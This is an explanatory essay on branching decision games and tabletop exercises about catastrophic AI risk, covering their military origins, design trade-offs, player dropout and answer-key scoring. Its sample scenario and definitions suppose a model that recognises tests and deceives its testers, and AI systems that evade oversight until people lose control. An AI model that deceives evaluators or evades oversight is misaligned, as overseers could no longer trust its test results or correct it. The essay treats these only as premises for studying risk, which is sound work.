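# Branching decision games about catastrophic AI risk: how they work, what they reveal and how far to trust them

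## What is a branching decision game?

A branching decision game is a short exercise in which a player reads about a situation, picks one of several responses, learns what happens next and picks again. The format descends from map problems that armies set for their officers. In games about catastrophic AI risk, the player plays someone with power over an advanced AI system or over the response to one that has gone wrong.

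Here is an invented turn. The player runs an AI company that plans to release a new model in eight days. The head of testing reports that the model passed every safety test, but that it behaved worse in a few runs that looked like ordinary use. Perhaps it can recognise a test and is deceiving the testers. Perhaps those runs were a fluke. A rival company will release its own model within the month. The player may:

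- release on schedule and monitor the model closely;
- delay for six weeks and bring in outside testers;
- cancel the release and report the finding to the government.

If the player delays, they learn on the next page that the rival has released its model and two large customers have left. The outside testers cannot confirm or rule out the deception, and they want training records that the company's lawyers would rather keep private. The player then chooses from three new responses.

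The written situation is the *scenario*. This one is a *branching scenario* because each choice leads to a different next situation, so it can be drawn as a tree. A *decision point* is any place in the tree where the player must choose, and the *options* are the listed responses. *Adjudication* means deciding what happens as a result of a choice. Here the author adjudicated in advance by writing the page on which the customers leave, while other exercises use rules, dice or a referee's judgement. The *facilitator* runs the session and often adjudicates as well. Some games also have an *answer key*, the standard for marking choices as better or worse, which is hard to write for a problem nobody has yet faced.

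After the game, players explain and reconsider their choices in a discussion called the *debrief*. In the AI role-plays described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020), the facilitator uses the debrief to reveal whatever the game had kept hidden. Players then judge how well they served the goals of their role and record any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved their actions. This record is useful because when one person decides what happens, that person's assumptions about the world affect every result.

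### Three sizes of exercise

Most of the evidence about AI decision games comes from larger, related exercises. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three basic types of game. A *decision game* gives people a prompt and some questions, and the facilitator then asks them to explain their answers. A *tabletop exercise* is a facilitated discussion in which people in assigned roles respond to an unfolding scenario. In a *wargame*, opposing players make decisions that affect one another, and the largest wargames last for days.

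| | Decision game | Tabletop exercise | Full-scale wargame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing time | One to two hours | Usually a few hours | Several days, sometimes over a week |
| Cost | Least preparation; works nearly as well online | More preparation, though one facilitator can often run it | Months to a year or more of planning, and a large staff |
| Freedom of action | Answers to set questions, or a choice from a list | Actions that players propose in their roles | Moves and countermoves by opposing teams |
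| Adjudication | Often none; otherwise a fixed script | The facilitator's judgement, or simple structured rules | Often a separate group of referees, the "white cell" |

Length doesn't reliably separate decision games from tabletop exercises. Girven, writing about exercises at the American research organisation RAND, counts 52 runs of what he calls tabletops, each of which took two hours. By length alone, those would be decision games. A clearer difference is that a player in a tabletop exercise, unlike one in a decision game, may propose something nobody wrote down beforehand, and the facilitator then has to work out on the spot what would follow.

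Larger exercises yield more detailed information but take more of experts' time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat the choice of size as a trade-off between the two, and suggest that small games can identify which scenarios deserve a larger one.

A decision game need not branch. Often the players' decisions only prompt discussion and don't change the scenario. When choices do have outcomes, the designer has usually fixed them in advance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare this to a Choose Your Own Adventure story, a children's book in which the reader picks an action and turns to the page listed beside it. In such a game, as in the book, the same choices always lead to the same story, a player can go back and try another option, and nothing can happen that the author did not write.

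Because hundreds of people can face an identical problem, a teacher or researcher can compare their answers. But players can't choose a good response that the game's author overlooked. Biggs and Anderson (2025), in *Using Tactical Decision Games as a Cognitive Assessment and Development Tool*, point out that in military decision games that list their options, a player's choice may be weak evidence of how they think if they would really have done none of the things listed. They add that it is hard to become absorbed in a brief scenario, which may weaken whatever carries over to a stressful situation.

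### From map problems to AI crises

Historians of the format disagree about where it started. Gruetzemacher and colleagues trace decision games to British use in the Second World War. Gudmundsson's *A Short History of TDGs* (tactical decision games) traces them instead to Germany, where officers worked through short map exercises called *Planspiel*, or planning game, which English-speaking armies imported in the late 1880s. Biggs and Anderson likewise describe Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century Prussian field marshal, visiting military academies to present a situation and lead the discussion afterwards. The German origin looks better supported. The British claim may be true of a particular wartime version, but the Second World War is probably too late a date for the format in general.

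Gudmundsson's history mostly describes the format's decline. The Germans wanted one person to produce a workable plan under time pressure. Those who imported the exercises used them to teach the correct layout of written orders, and gave teams of students an hour or more to work. By the First World War, some instructors were using books of problems with long model solutions, which students memorised and recited in class. In Gudmundsson's account, the format had died out by the end of the Second World War, partly because of the "school solution". The US Marine Corps later revived it. In *Designing good TDGs*, Schmitt describes a game as a sketch map and a couple of paragraphs, but admits after writing more than thirty that they are surprisingly hard to design.

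Players in these military games usually wrote their own orders, and the subject was a battle. Games began to include politics in the 1950s. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of the first political-military games at RAND, compares two versions of a "Cold War Game" that rival divisions built there in the mid-1950s. The mathematicians wanted a game they could express in numbers and analyse with game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. Their players used nuclear weapons repeatedly. In one session the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and the third player, "a synthetic Middle East", then occupied them both. The social scientists built a freer and more realistic game, in which nobody launched a nuclear weapon. One participant recalled feeling crushed by responsibility, and noticed that people who had called for bold policies in print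 became cautious once they had to make the decisions.

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference to realism, which made the players feel how serious their actions were. That may well be right, but mathematicians played one game and social scientists the other, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of who was playing.

The social scientists' version spread to the State Department and to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield became one of its main developers. In his lecture *Political Gaming* (1959), Bloomfield told the US Army War College that people still raised their eyebrows at "the notion of grown men playing such games".

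Two years later officials were playing them during a crisis. The archive record *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* describes a game held from 8 to 11 September, within a month of the building of the Berlin Wall. Players from the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House formed two teams of about four and made four moves each. Referees used their judgement instead of fixed rules, a method called "free" adjudication. The same file includes a memorandum on a Berlin game at Camp David, the presidential retreat, at the end of the month. The Hoover Institution credits the Berlin game to Thomas Schelling, the RAND strategist who later won a Nobel prize, and names Henry Kissinger among the players.

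Scenario writing developed alongside the crisis games. Herman Kahn and others at RAND pioneered it in the 1960s to prepare for several plausible futures without relying on any one of them. The oil company Shell made it famous in business by coming through the 1973 oil crisis better than its competitors.

The closest predecessor of the on-screen branching game is probably the one that Shubik and Brewer describe in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (1971). It had one player, a computer and partly fixed rules. Shubik and Brewer wanted an alternative to both free-form and rigid games. Nobody could repeat a free-form game exactly, so it produced little that counted as research. Rigid games were repeatable, but players normally couldn't explore any branch that the designer had left out. Today's branching games have the same limitation.

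AI became a subject of these games fairly late. In July 2017 three researchers in Oxford and Cambridge tried out an unstructured role-play about AI strategy, which grew into the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now number in the hundreds (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can). In one of them, reported in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players act as the US president's senior national security advisers and respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

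### What goes wrong in the scenarios

Three ideas recur in these games. The first is a *misaligned AI*, a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model in the sample turn may be one. If it behaves well only when it detects a test, good test results are weak evidence that it is safe, which makes the choice difficult.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, links the danger to systems that could evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. The safety organisation Apollo Research compared definitions and found that some include failures already occurring, while others cover only highly advanced or even superintelligent AI. It proposes three grades: deviation,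 bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A scenario writer should say which meaning is intended, because players face a different decision if they think engineers can still shut the system down than if they think nobody ever will.

An *AI race* is a competition among companies or states to build the most capable AI first, which puts pressure on them to cut safety work. In the sample turn, that pressure comes from the rival's release date. A race can do harm even if no system is misaligned, and it can also lead a company to release a misaligned system that more testing would have caught.

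### Why play through it at all?

Forecasters normally begin with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy group, starts from this problem and adds that the usual substitutes for base rates have done poorly. By one analysis, forecasts in a 2019 tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance, though other researchers rate the AI forecasting record of the website that hosted it somewhat higher. In another project, skilled forecasters and subject experts argued about AI extinction risk for months, but their views did not converge. Convergence Analysis concludes that planners should also test their strategies against several different futures, without waiting for agreement on which is likely.

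That is an argument for writing scenarios. Why have people act them out? Avin and colleagues collect five conditions from earlier writers under which role-play suits a problem:

- the outcome depends on decisions by several parties that affect one another;
- the available choices are unclear or poorly known;
- large organisations may have to work together;
- large changes are likely;
- the decision makers are in conflict.

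An AI crisis plausibly meets all five, but a branching game for one player leaves out much of what they require, because nobody else makes decisions and the author has already set the choices. The best argument for exercises about AI is therefore an argument for tabletops and wargames. Single-player branching games need a different justification, such as being cheap, quick and easy to repeat.

People play these games because there are no past AI catastrophes to study, which also means nobody can check a game against a real one.

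### What the games are for

Elizabeth Bartels, a policy researcher who has co-directed RAND's Center for Gaming, sorts policy games by purpose into four types, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. The sample turn could be used for all four. To *explore a system*, a researcher would have experts play it and explain how they think such a crisis would develop. To *compare conditions*, the researcher might give half the players a rival that is about to release and the other half no rival, then see which group delays more often. To *invent options*, players would write a fourth response of their own. To *evaluate actions*, someone would mark the three responses against a standard. A fixed script suits comparing conditions, because everything except the rival stays the same, but it is close to useless for inventing options.

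Bartels's types of game all collect information for people who study or make policy. Many AI games have other aims, so an account in Lawfare lists teaching alongside exploration and analysis. It helps to distinguish four uses of AI games, because success means something different in each.

A game succeeds at *teaching* if players afterwards understand the problem better or make better decisions about it, and at *persuading* if they come away more worried or more in favour of some policy. The same session can do both, and one stated purpose of Intelligence Rising is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. But a vivid game could also persuade people of something false.

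*Finding gaps in plans* is a more modest aim, and its results are in some ways more reliable. Suppose officials playing the sample turn discover that no agency has the authority to receive the company's report. That gap is real even if the scenario is far-fetched, and one session is enough to find it.

*Forecasting* is the most demanding use, because it treats what players do as evidence of what people in power would do. It depends on *calibration*, which is how closely the choices or outcomes in exercises match real decisions. Experienced gamers have tended to be wary of this use. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises sponsors to expect broad questions to produce areas for further analysis, and narrow questions to produce specific hypotheses. In a passage Hanfling quotes in *Reviving war-game scholarship at MIT*, Schelling granted that games "may not predict Pearl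 Harbor", though he thought they might have taught something else useful.

One forecasting method is nonetheless built on role-play. In *simulated interaction*, people act out the parties to a conflict, and the decision they reach together is the forecast. In *role thinking*, one person predicts a party's decision by imagining being in its position, without acting it out with anyone. Playing a branching game alone is much closer to role thinking, because nobody acts out the other parties. The rival company in the sample turn, for example, releases its model because the author wrote that it would.

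## How are branching games about AI risk built?

The author of a branching game has to write every page that a player might reach. Suppose the game about the AI company and its suspicious model runs for eight decision points, with three options at each. The number of routes from start to finish is then

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3^8 = 6,561.

A game with eight decisions and three options at each has 6,561 possible routes. If no two routes ever meet, each one needs its own ending. The pages before the endings add another 3,280, so the author has to write 9,841 pages, and each player reads nine of them. At 150 words a page, the whole game is about 1.5 million words long, of which a player sees 1,350.

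Few authors have tried to write a story in which every option leads to its own separate branch. According to Jones, in *The Authorial Burden*, the longest finished story of this kind gives the reader nine choices with two options each, which makes 512 endings. Its author, Damon Wakes, would have to write 1,024 more passages to add a tenth choice. Fabulich (2011), in *By the Numbers*, a guide from the publisher Choice of Games, notes that a traditional gamebook of 110 pages tells a story only about six pages long.

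A full tree is also a poor research tool because researchers couldn't compare the players' answers. It contains 2,187 versions of the eighth decision, so if 1,000 people played, more than half of those versions would have no players.

### Cutting the tree down

Authors usually limit the number of pages by merging branches. For example, a player might choose to release a model, delay it or cancel it. The next page could describe the immediate result, and the page after that could be the same for all three choices, with a journalist having obtained the test records. If a game has eight decisions with three options each, merging after every decision reduces it to 33 pages: eight situations, 24 short results and one ending. Players can still take 6,561 routes through those pages, so the number of routes is a very poor measure of how much the choices matter.

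Fabulich objects that in a story like this, nothing the reader picks in the early chapters changes the later ones. Jones calls the extreme case, where even the next paragraph is the same, an "empty choice", and expects players to see through it, especially on a second reading. *Choice Poetics (Peter Mawhorter)* (2019) reports that the researcher Peter Mawhorter calls it a "false choice". In a game about catastrophe, such a choice can mislead players as well as annoy them. A player who cancels the release and then meets the same disaster as everyone else may conclude that caution is useless, when the author only wanted to write fewer pages. Merging helps researchers, though, because all 1,000 players then face the eighth decision in the same words.

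Fabulich's solution is "delayed branching", in which an early choice changes a score that determines what happens later. In *Choice of the Dragon*, the dragon wins a fair duel several chapters later if it has favoured brutality, and loses if it has favoured finesse. An AI game could similarly keep a safety score and let the company contain a runaway model only if the score is high enough.

The drawback of a score is that it doesn't show how the player earned it. If each of the eight choices adds zero, one or two points, the 6,561 routes produce only 17 possible totals, and 1,107 routes share the middle total of eight. A company that did no safety work for four turns and then did everything possible would score the same as one that took moderate care throughout. In reality the order would matter a lot, since a company can't take back a dangerous model that others have already copied. Tracking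 more variables would restore some of the detail, but Jones warns that their combinations multiply too. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 possible states. Ashwell (2015), in *Standard Patterns in Choice-Based Games*, adds that a story needs to be fairly long before changes in such variables build up enough to notice, which is awkward for a game meant to fit into an hour.

An author can also limit the endings. Ashwell describes the "gauntlet", a single main line whose side branches soon rejoin it or end in death. It is perhaps the easiest shape to write, and most players see most of the important material. A gauntlet with eight decisions and one safe option at each takes 25 pages. But players mostly learn which answer the author had in mind, because their character dies when they choose another.

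A less punishing version appears in CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, from a European think tank. Its five scenarios rest mainly on two questions, whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control it. Each scenario then splits in two, for ten endings. The reader can at least see which questions the authors thought most important. (A language model could write missing pages during play, but players would then no longer share a fixed script.)

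### A branching story written with scientists

The climate game *Survive the Century*, released in 2021, combines several of these methods, and its makers documented where the branches came from. The player edits the world's most trusted newspaper from 2021 to 2100. The first decision, according to Grist, is whether to campaign for a global fund that protects every country from Covid-19 or to leave each nation to fend for itself. Another, mentioned in Acumen's *Can you survive the century*, is whether to let oil companies buy advertising space to argue that the world is cutting emissions too fast.

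The stories began at a five-day workshop in Maryland in 2019, described in *From fAIrplay to climate wars* (Pereira, Morrow and colleagues, 2021). The 19 participants, mostly researchers but including three novelists, worked in three groups. Each group imagined the world in 2100, worked out how it could have got there from the present, and looked for moments when events could have gone very differently. One such moment came when the world first committed to removing carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale. Countries might also cut their emissions quickly, or they might use removal as an excuse not to. While the groups worked, the facilitators threw them plastic balls containing surprise events, such as the collapse of coral reefs. One group turned its story into a playable draft and had the other participants choose the path.

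Pereira and colleagues regard each branching point as a hypothesis about how societies respond to a changing climate. That seems a good rule for AI games too, because it puts the branches where experts are unsure instead of where they would make the plot more exciting. But nobody chooses whether a whole society will relax its efforts, so that kind of branch is hard to present as a player's decision. Making the player an editor who can shift public opinion is a neat solution, but it gives one person far more control over history than any real editor has.

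Two of the workshop's branches also merge. In one, societies adopt a new environmental ethic after a wave of migration. In the other, they fight devastating wars first, then adopt a similar ethic and reach a similar outcome. The merge depends on the theory that people rebuild on better principles after a collapse, but no one knows whether they would.

In *Survive the Century*, a display tracks temperature, conflict and the economy during play, and in some branches a die roll can wipe out humanity after a failed attempt to engineer the climate (Khan, 2021). The makers linked the game to a climate simulator, and the ecologist Christopher Trisos checked that each decision led to an outcome consistent with the science.

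Such checks work much better for temperatures than for politics. SESYNC's *Survive the Century Lesson*, a teaching guide from the research centre that hosted the workshop, acknowledges this by telling teachers that the game advocates the Green New Deal and having students debate the designers' ideology. Beckbessinger, Nicholson and Trisos say on the *Survive the Century* site that they hope to leave players less hopeless about the future, which is a persuasive aim as well as an educational one.

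### Choosing policies and choosing beliefs

Most AI games were made without such a workshop. Each of the four below had one lead designer, and three of them rely more on running calculations than on a tree of written pages.

In Jack Stennett's browser game, the player sets AI policy for the whole world. *AI Governance Strategy Builder*, the post that introduced the game, lists nine overall approaches, from laissez-faire to a global moratorium, and 32 institutions, laws and technical controls. If players could combine one approach with any set of these measures, there would be 9 × 2^32 possible plans, or about 39 billion. That is too many to write a page for each, so the game scores plans with a formula. The formula combines the player's policies with an assumed state of the world, then adds bonuses for policies that help each other and penalties for those that clash. The program then runs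 a *Monte Carlo simulation*, repeating the calculation many times with random variation and counting how often humanity survives.

The player first chooses which world to play in. "Yudkowsky World" is named after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, and Stennett's demonstration plan succeeded 0% of the time there. The player can instead choose a world based on the outlook of Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks such fears are misplaced, and try leaving the companies alone. The player then sets a budget and chooses what the *AI Governance Strategy Game* calls "the fundamental approach that will guide all other decisions". After that, the player chooses institutions, laws and controls, without being told about any events in the world between choices.

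The player submits a plan and never has to respond to events. One reader suggested replacing the large menus with a chain of smaller choices, and Stennett agreed, imagining a version that would follow an AI race month by month. The existing design does show that policies interact and that the best plan depends on how dangerous one assumes AI to be. But players may mistake a success rate for a research finding when it comes from bonuses and penalties built into the game. Stennett says the game doesn't really capture what makes AI governance difficult.

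Players of the *Singularity Possibilities Map* answer about 20 questions from a pool of roughly 50 and make no decisions. According to the start screen, which evanevan shared on a technology forum in *Show HN*, the questions take five minutes. They start with how fast AI advances, move on to whether anyone can control it, and finish with what companies and governments do. Fixed rules then match the answers to one of 28 endings, ranging from "The Flourishing" to "The Ruin", with the message that players' beliefs already commit them to a particular future.

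That's only partly true, because the player has to give a single answer to each question, even though most people are unsure. Suppose a player thinks there is a 60% chance that people can control advanced AI and, if they can, a 60% chance that governments will manage it well. Picking the likelier answer each time leads to a good future, but by the player's own estimates that future has only a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6). The player never reads about loss of control, which is more likely at 40%.

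The *Map of AI futures*, an interactive flowchart on a similar theme, avoids this problem by having users enter their own probabilities and then charting all the outcomes at once. Many people have never thought about these probabilities, but the chart can show a player that the most likely ending isn't the one they would reach by choosing the most likely answer to each question.

The number of endings that share an outcome doesn't measure how likely that outcome is. Four of the 28 endings in the *Singularity Possibilities Map* belong to a family called "The Plateau" because the map's author divided that possibility into four, which is no reason to give it a one-in-seven chance.

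### Running an AI company

The other two games put the player in a race. In *The Choice Before Us*, the player starts with a small AI laboratory, and a rival appears as the laboratory grows. Nick explains in *A browser game about AI safety* that a player who builds too slowly loses resources to the rival, while one who builds too fast without making the AI safe loses the game for everybody. The player therefore has to balance growth and safety as both numbers rise.

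Late in the game, the player reaches a clear decision point, where their actions can support or oppose a proposed AI safety framework. If the framework passes, the rival will probably cheat and the authorities will shut it down. This assumption is generous, because the authorities catch the cheating and have the power to act, and the player's competitor suffers. In an equally plausible script, the rival would cheat for years without anyone noticing, and a player who met that version might well oppose the framework next time.

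Players win by building "Tool AI", systems of limited scope that help people without replacing them. This idea also comes from outside the game. Nick made the game for the *Keep The Future Human* contest, run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The rules required entries to explore or illustrate the main messages of an essay with the same title, which argues for powerful tools under guaranteed human control in place of AGI. A player who wins has therefore learned what the essay recommends, but has gained no evidence that it would work. Nick says the game is not a simulation and that some of its trade-offs were made for fun.

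In *Project Basilisk* (motion-cactus, 2026), released in March 2026, the player runs an AI company as its chief executive. The player hires researchers, buys computing power, finds customers and tries to reach AGI before anyone else. A simulation of the business continuously calculates income, research and demand from these decisions, and the player loses by going bankrupt or falling too far behind. The designer wanted players to feel how competition wears down even principled founders.

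One decision is whether to deploy a system early or wait. A player commented that they had never won by waiting, because early deployment brought in so much more demand. Another reported winning with "the verification", apparently the slower choice. Two comments can't establish how much waiting hurts a player's chances. But if deploying early is usually the better strategy, experienced players will choose it more often because they have learned the rules, and anyone using the game to study people could easily mistake that for recklessness.

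The rules of Project Basilisk also changed. Its version history, *all updates for Project Basilisk* (2026), records that on 31 March the designer added a second half about alignment, with 15 endings and a choice of how much autonomy to give the AI. The same update made the rivals slower at the start and faster towards the end. A count that pooled choices from before and after that date would combine choices made under different rules.

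### What dropout does to the numbers

Nearly two-thirds of the people who started the first public version of *Project Basilisk* left within five minutes. After a day, under 1% had finished, though the designer meant the game to take about 80 minutes. Nearly half of those who left had clicked around, couldn't tell what to do and gave up, and many others left before reading the first message, so most weren't refusing a hard ethical choice.

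The designer responded by adding a tutorial, and players who completed it finished the game at four times the rate of those who didn't. The tutorial probably helped, but patient people are more likely both to sit through a tutorial and to finish a long game, so some of the difference would have appeared even if the tutorial were useless. Showing it to a random half of new players would test how much it helps.

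This is *self-selection*, which means that people are in the data because of a choice they made, and that choice may be related to what is being measured. It affects even simple averages. By the count on the game's page, people had played 1,901 times for 1,658 hours in total, or about 52 minutes each time. If two-thirds of them left within five minutes, as on the first release, the rest must have averaged around two and a half hours, and hardly anyone played for 52 minutes. Ratings also depend on the audience. The game has 3.3 stars from 70 ratings on the site where motion-cactus posted it, and 4.4 from ten on the page that monocular, in *Project Basilisk*, keeps on another site. Ten ratings are very few, but the designer also found that visitors from some websites got much further into the game than visitors from others.

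Counting only the people who finish can badly distort a statistic about choices. Suppose 10,000 people start a game like this one, and half would deploy early while half would wait. If 1.5% of the early deployers finish but only 0.5% of those who wait do, perhaps because waiting makes the game harder, then 75 of the 100 finishers will have deployed early. A journalist could truthfully report that three-quarters of the people who completed the game rushed out an unsafe AI, even though the starters were evenly split.

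If we know nothing about the players who left, the 75 early deployers among the finishers tell us only that the number among all starters could be anywhere from 75 to 9,975. More players wouldn't help, because a million starters with the same dropout rate would leave the same range in percentage terms.

*Survive the Century* had more than 15,000 players in its first two weeks. Its co-creator Sam Beckbessinger told Grist that almost everyone builds an ecological utopia first, then goes back to destroy the planet, and took this as a sign of what people want. That may be right, but people who open a climate game are not a random sample, and the opening page has already offered them utopia or their "inner sociopath". Replays also make the totals harder to interpret. The SESYNC lesson has whole classes start with the most selfish choices so that they can see the planet die by the 2060s, and in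 the game's records those students would look like people who preferred catastrophe.

Designers can fix some of these problems with little effort. They can put an important decision in the first two minutes, before most people leave, and record only each person's first attempt. They can also publish how many players reached each decision alongside what those players chose. To draw conclusions about the public, or about people who run AI companies, they would have to recruit people from those groups and get nearly all of them to finish.

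## How can a choice be marked when nobody knows the right answer?

Even a complete record of play shows only what the players chose. To judge whether they chose well, the designer needs an answer key. For an AI catastrophe, the key can come from a model of where each option leads, the choices of an expert panel, or a list of points that good reasoning should include. Depending on the key, a high score shows that the player picked options that lead to good outcomes in the model, agreed with the panel, or covered the points on the list, but it doesn't prove that the player would have prevented a catastrophe.

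### The designer's model

An AI laboratory with a rival close behind has a new model that is dangerously misaligned with probability *p*. If the model is misaligned, continuing to develop it will cause a catastrophe, so continuing carries a risk of *p*.

The player could pause. That removes the danger from their own model but gives the rival a 0.5 chance of taking the lead, and a rival in the lead causes a catastrophe with probability 0.3. The risk from pausing is therefore

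0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

Or the player could stop work and ask the rival to stop too. This joint halt succeeds with probability 0.4, in which case the risk is zero. If it fails, the rival has used the weeks of talks to catch up, and its chance of taking the lead rises to 0.8. The risk from seeking a halt is therefore

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.144.

Here are the risks under three sets of beliefs:

| | *p* = 0.30, halt succeeds with probability 0.4 | *p* = 0.05, halt succeeds with probability 0.4 | *p* = 0.30, halt succeeds with probability 0.3 |
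|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.30 | **0.05** | 0.30 |
| Pause | 0.15 | 0.15 | **0.15** |
| Seek a joint halt | **0.144** | 0.144 | 0.168 |

If the model has a 30% chance of being misaligned, seeking the halt is best, though only by 0.006. At 5%, continuing is best by a wide margin. The best choice changes at *p* = 0.144, where continuing and seeking the halt are equally risky.

The halt's narrow advantage also depends on how willing the rival is to stop. If the halt succeeds with probability *s*, its risk is (1 − *s*) × 0.8 × 0.3, which equals the 0.15 risk from pausing when *s* = 0.375. Below that, asking for a halt is riskier than pausing, because a failed request helps the rival. The designer's guess of 0.4 is only slightly higher, so a player who guesses 0.35 should pause but would be marked wrong under the designer's key.

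Halving the danger from the rival halves the risk of both pausing and the halt, so their order never changes. But continuing is the safest option only if *p* is less than 0.48 times the danger from a rival in the lead. To choose it for safety, players must think the rival would be more than twice as dangerous as they are themselves, which is easy to believe about a competitor.

So a high score against this key proves that the player shares the designer's estimates, or has replayed the game often enough to learn them. If the scenario states the numbers, it proves that the player can do the sum. (The sum also leaves out plenty, such as the model's benefits and whatever the laboratory might learn during a pause.)

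Marking players by how their game ends is unfair if the program decides the ending by chance. A player who continues at *p* = 0.30 avoids a catastrophe seven times in ten, while about one in seven of those who seek the halt meets one. A plain right-or-wrong mark isn't much better, because it treats pausing and continuing as equal mistakes, although pausing adds 0.006 to the risk and continuing adds 0.156. Taking off marks in proportion to the added risk would be fairer.

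### Asking players for their probabilities

Two players might both continue, one thinking the model has a 5% chance of being misaligned and the other 30%. If they agree with the designer about everything else, the first has picked the safest option by their own estimates, while the second has accepted twice the risk they needed to. A bare score gives them the same mark. A third player might pause because they think a halt has only a 30% chance of success. The key marks that player wrong, even though they chose well by their own estimates.

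A designer can tell these players apart by asking for five numbers: the chance that the model is misaligned, the chance that the rival takes the lead after a pause, the chance that it does so after a failed halt, the danger from a rival in the lead, and the chance that a halt succeeds. The program can then work out which option fits those beliefs and give a definite answer on whether the player's choice follows from them. Whether the beliefs are reasonable is a separate question that mostly has no definite answer, but the debrief can now focus on the number on which two players differ.

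Consistency is a weak test, though, because someone who puts the danger at one in a million can choose to continue and still pass it. Players can also invent numbers to justify a choice they have already made, so it is probably better to ask for their estimates before showing them the options. The designer also has to ask what benefits players expect and how much risk they would accept for them, because a player who accepts extra risk may not be confused if they expect the model to cure diseases and think that worth some danger.

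### Agreement with experts

Employers have long faced a milder version of this problem. In a *situational judgement test*, a job applicant reads about an awkward situation at work, such as a colleague taking credit for someone else's report, and judges several possible responses. Employers have used such tests for almost a century, according to *Literature Summary*, a review for the US Air Force (Sullivan, Whetzel and McCloy, 2019). The situations are often too complicated for one answer to be clearly correct, so scorers treat answers as more correct or less correct.

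Test makers can build a scoring key from data by finding which answers go with good job performance. They can also derive it from a theory, as the designer of the laboratory example did, but this is rare in employment testing, partly because the best answer then tends to be obvious. Most often, they ask experts which answers are best.

HumRRO, the research organisation where Sullivan and colleagues work, often drafts seven to ten responses to a situation to end up with four or five. At least 15 people who know the work rate every response and pick the best and the worst, and they often have to explain why the best is better than the second best. HumRRO frequently also requires the experts' favourite to beat the runner-up by a statistically clear margin. That requirement is sensible for most jobs, but for AI catastrophe it would rule out many of the most important questions, because experts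 disagree about them.

How well do the scores predict anything? Researchers measure this with a correlation, where 0 means that scores carry no information about job performance and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. One meta-analysis, which pooled 118 results from 24,756 people, put the figure at 0.26. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that researchers had been exaggerating the value of many hiring methods through a faulty statistical correction. They cut many of the estimates by 0.10 to 0.20, but also arrived at 0.26 for situational judgement tests. Their figures for other methods were:

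- 0.42 for structured interviews;
- 0.31 for tests of cognitive ability;
- 0.19 for unstructured interviews;
- 0.07 for years of experience.

If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 means that the higher scorer of two people picked at random is the better worker about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation also varies between settings, and Sackett and colleagues' estimates imply that its true value is below 0.13 in about one setting in ten. Nearly all the studies behind the pooled figure tested people who already had the job. The tests also added only 0.01 to 0.02 to what employers could predict from intelligence and personality together. Such tests are still useful to someone hiring hundreds of people, but they are a poor basis for saying that one particular player has good judgement.

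These tests partly measure something other than judgement about the situation. Sullivan and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers deleted the situations and left only the responses, which made no difference for between 43% and 71% of the items. AI games look vulnerable to the same problem, since a player can guess that "delay and bring in outside testers" is the responsible answer without reading about the model. Designers could check by giving a second group only the options and seeing whether they score as well.

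Branching games also use the weakest answer format, having players pick one option. In one test, internal consistency, which measures how closely people's answers to different items are related, was only 0.24 out of a possible 1 when people picked just the most effective response, compared with 0.73 when they rated every response. Internal consistency understates the reliability of tests that measure several things at once, but the gap is large. A game can't follow more than one branch, but it can have the player rate all the options before choosing.

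Researchers could calculate even the modest 0.26 only because they could see how people did at work. Medical schools can follow their students into practice, and the review *Situational judgement test validity for selection* supports using these tests to choose students, but it still recommends better measures of how doctors perform. To validate an AI game in the same way, researchers would need the results of many people who had each steered a laboratory through a possible catastrophe, and nobody has done that. The worst outcomes might also leave nobody to do the study, and a good outcome could be due to luck rather than good decisions.

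Researchers could compare scores with something measurable, such as how well players forecast AI developments over the next year or handle an ordinary cyberattack. This would be worth doing, but it wouldn't show whether the same skill helps in a catastrophe. Researchers also can't assume that the correlation from office jobs applies to these games. As the National Academies point out, situational judgement tests can measure many different traits, so each new test needs its own evidence.

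An expert panel can still supply the answers, but without the evidence that made them worth copying. AI experts' opinions are also not stable enough for a marking key. In a large survey cited by Convergence Analysis, experts gave different answers depending on how the researchers phrased the question, and the researchers warned that even the averages were not an accurate guide.

The answer key can also depend on how experts' opinions are combined. Suppose 15 experts face the laboratory example, and eight put the chance of misalignment at 5% while seven put it at 60%. A majority vote would make continuing the right answer, but their average estimate is about 31%, which is high enough to make seeking a halt the right answer. Sullivan and colleagues report a similar discrepancy in workplace tests, where the response that experts most often pick as best doesn't always have the highest average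 rating.

Panels already mark work on AI policy. In a competition described in *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, judges with backgrounds in energy, national security, military affairs and AI policy graded five forecasts and 29 policy proposals. We may eventually learn whether the judges picked the right forecasts, but no government will try most of the proposals, so we may never learn whether the judges were right about those. A high score from a panel shows that the player thinks like the panel, which may help in training, but it can't show that the panel is right.

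### Marking the reasoning

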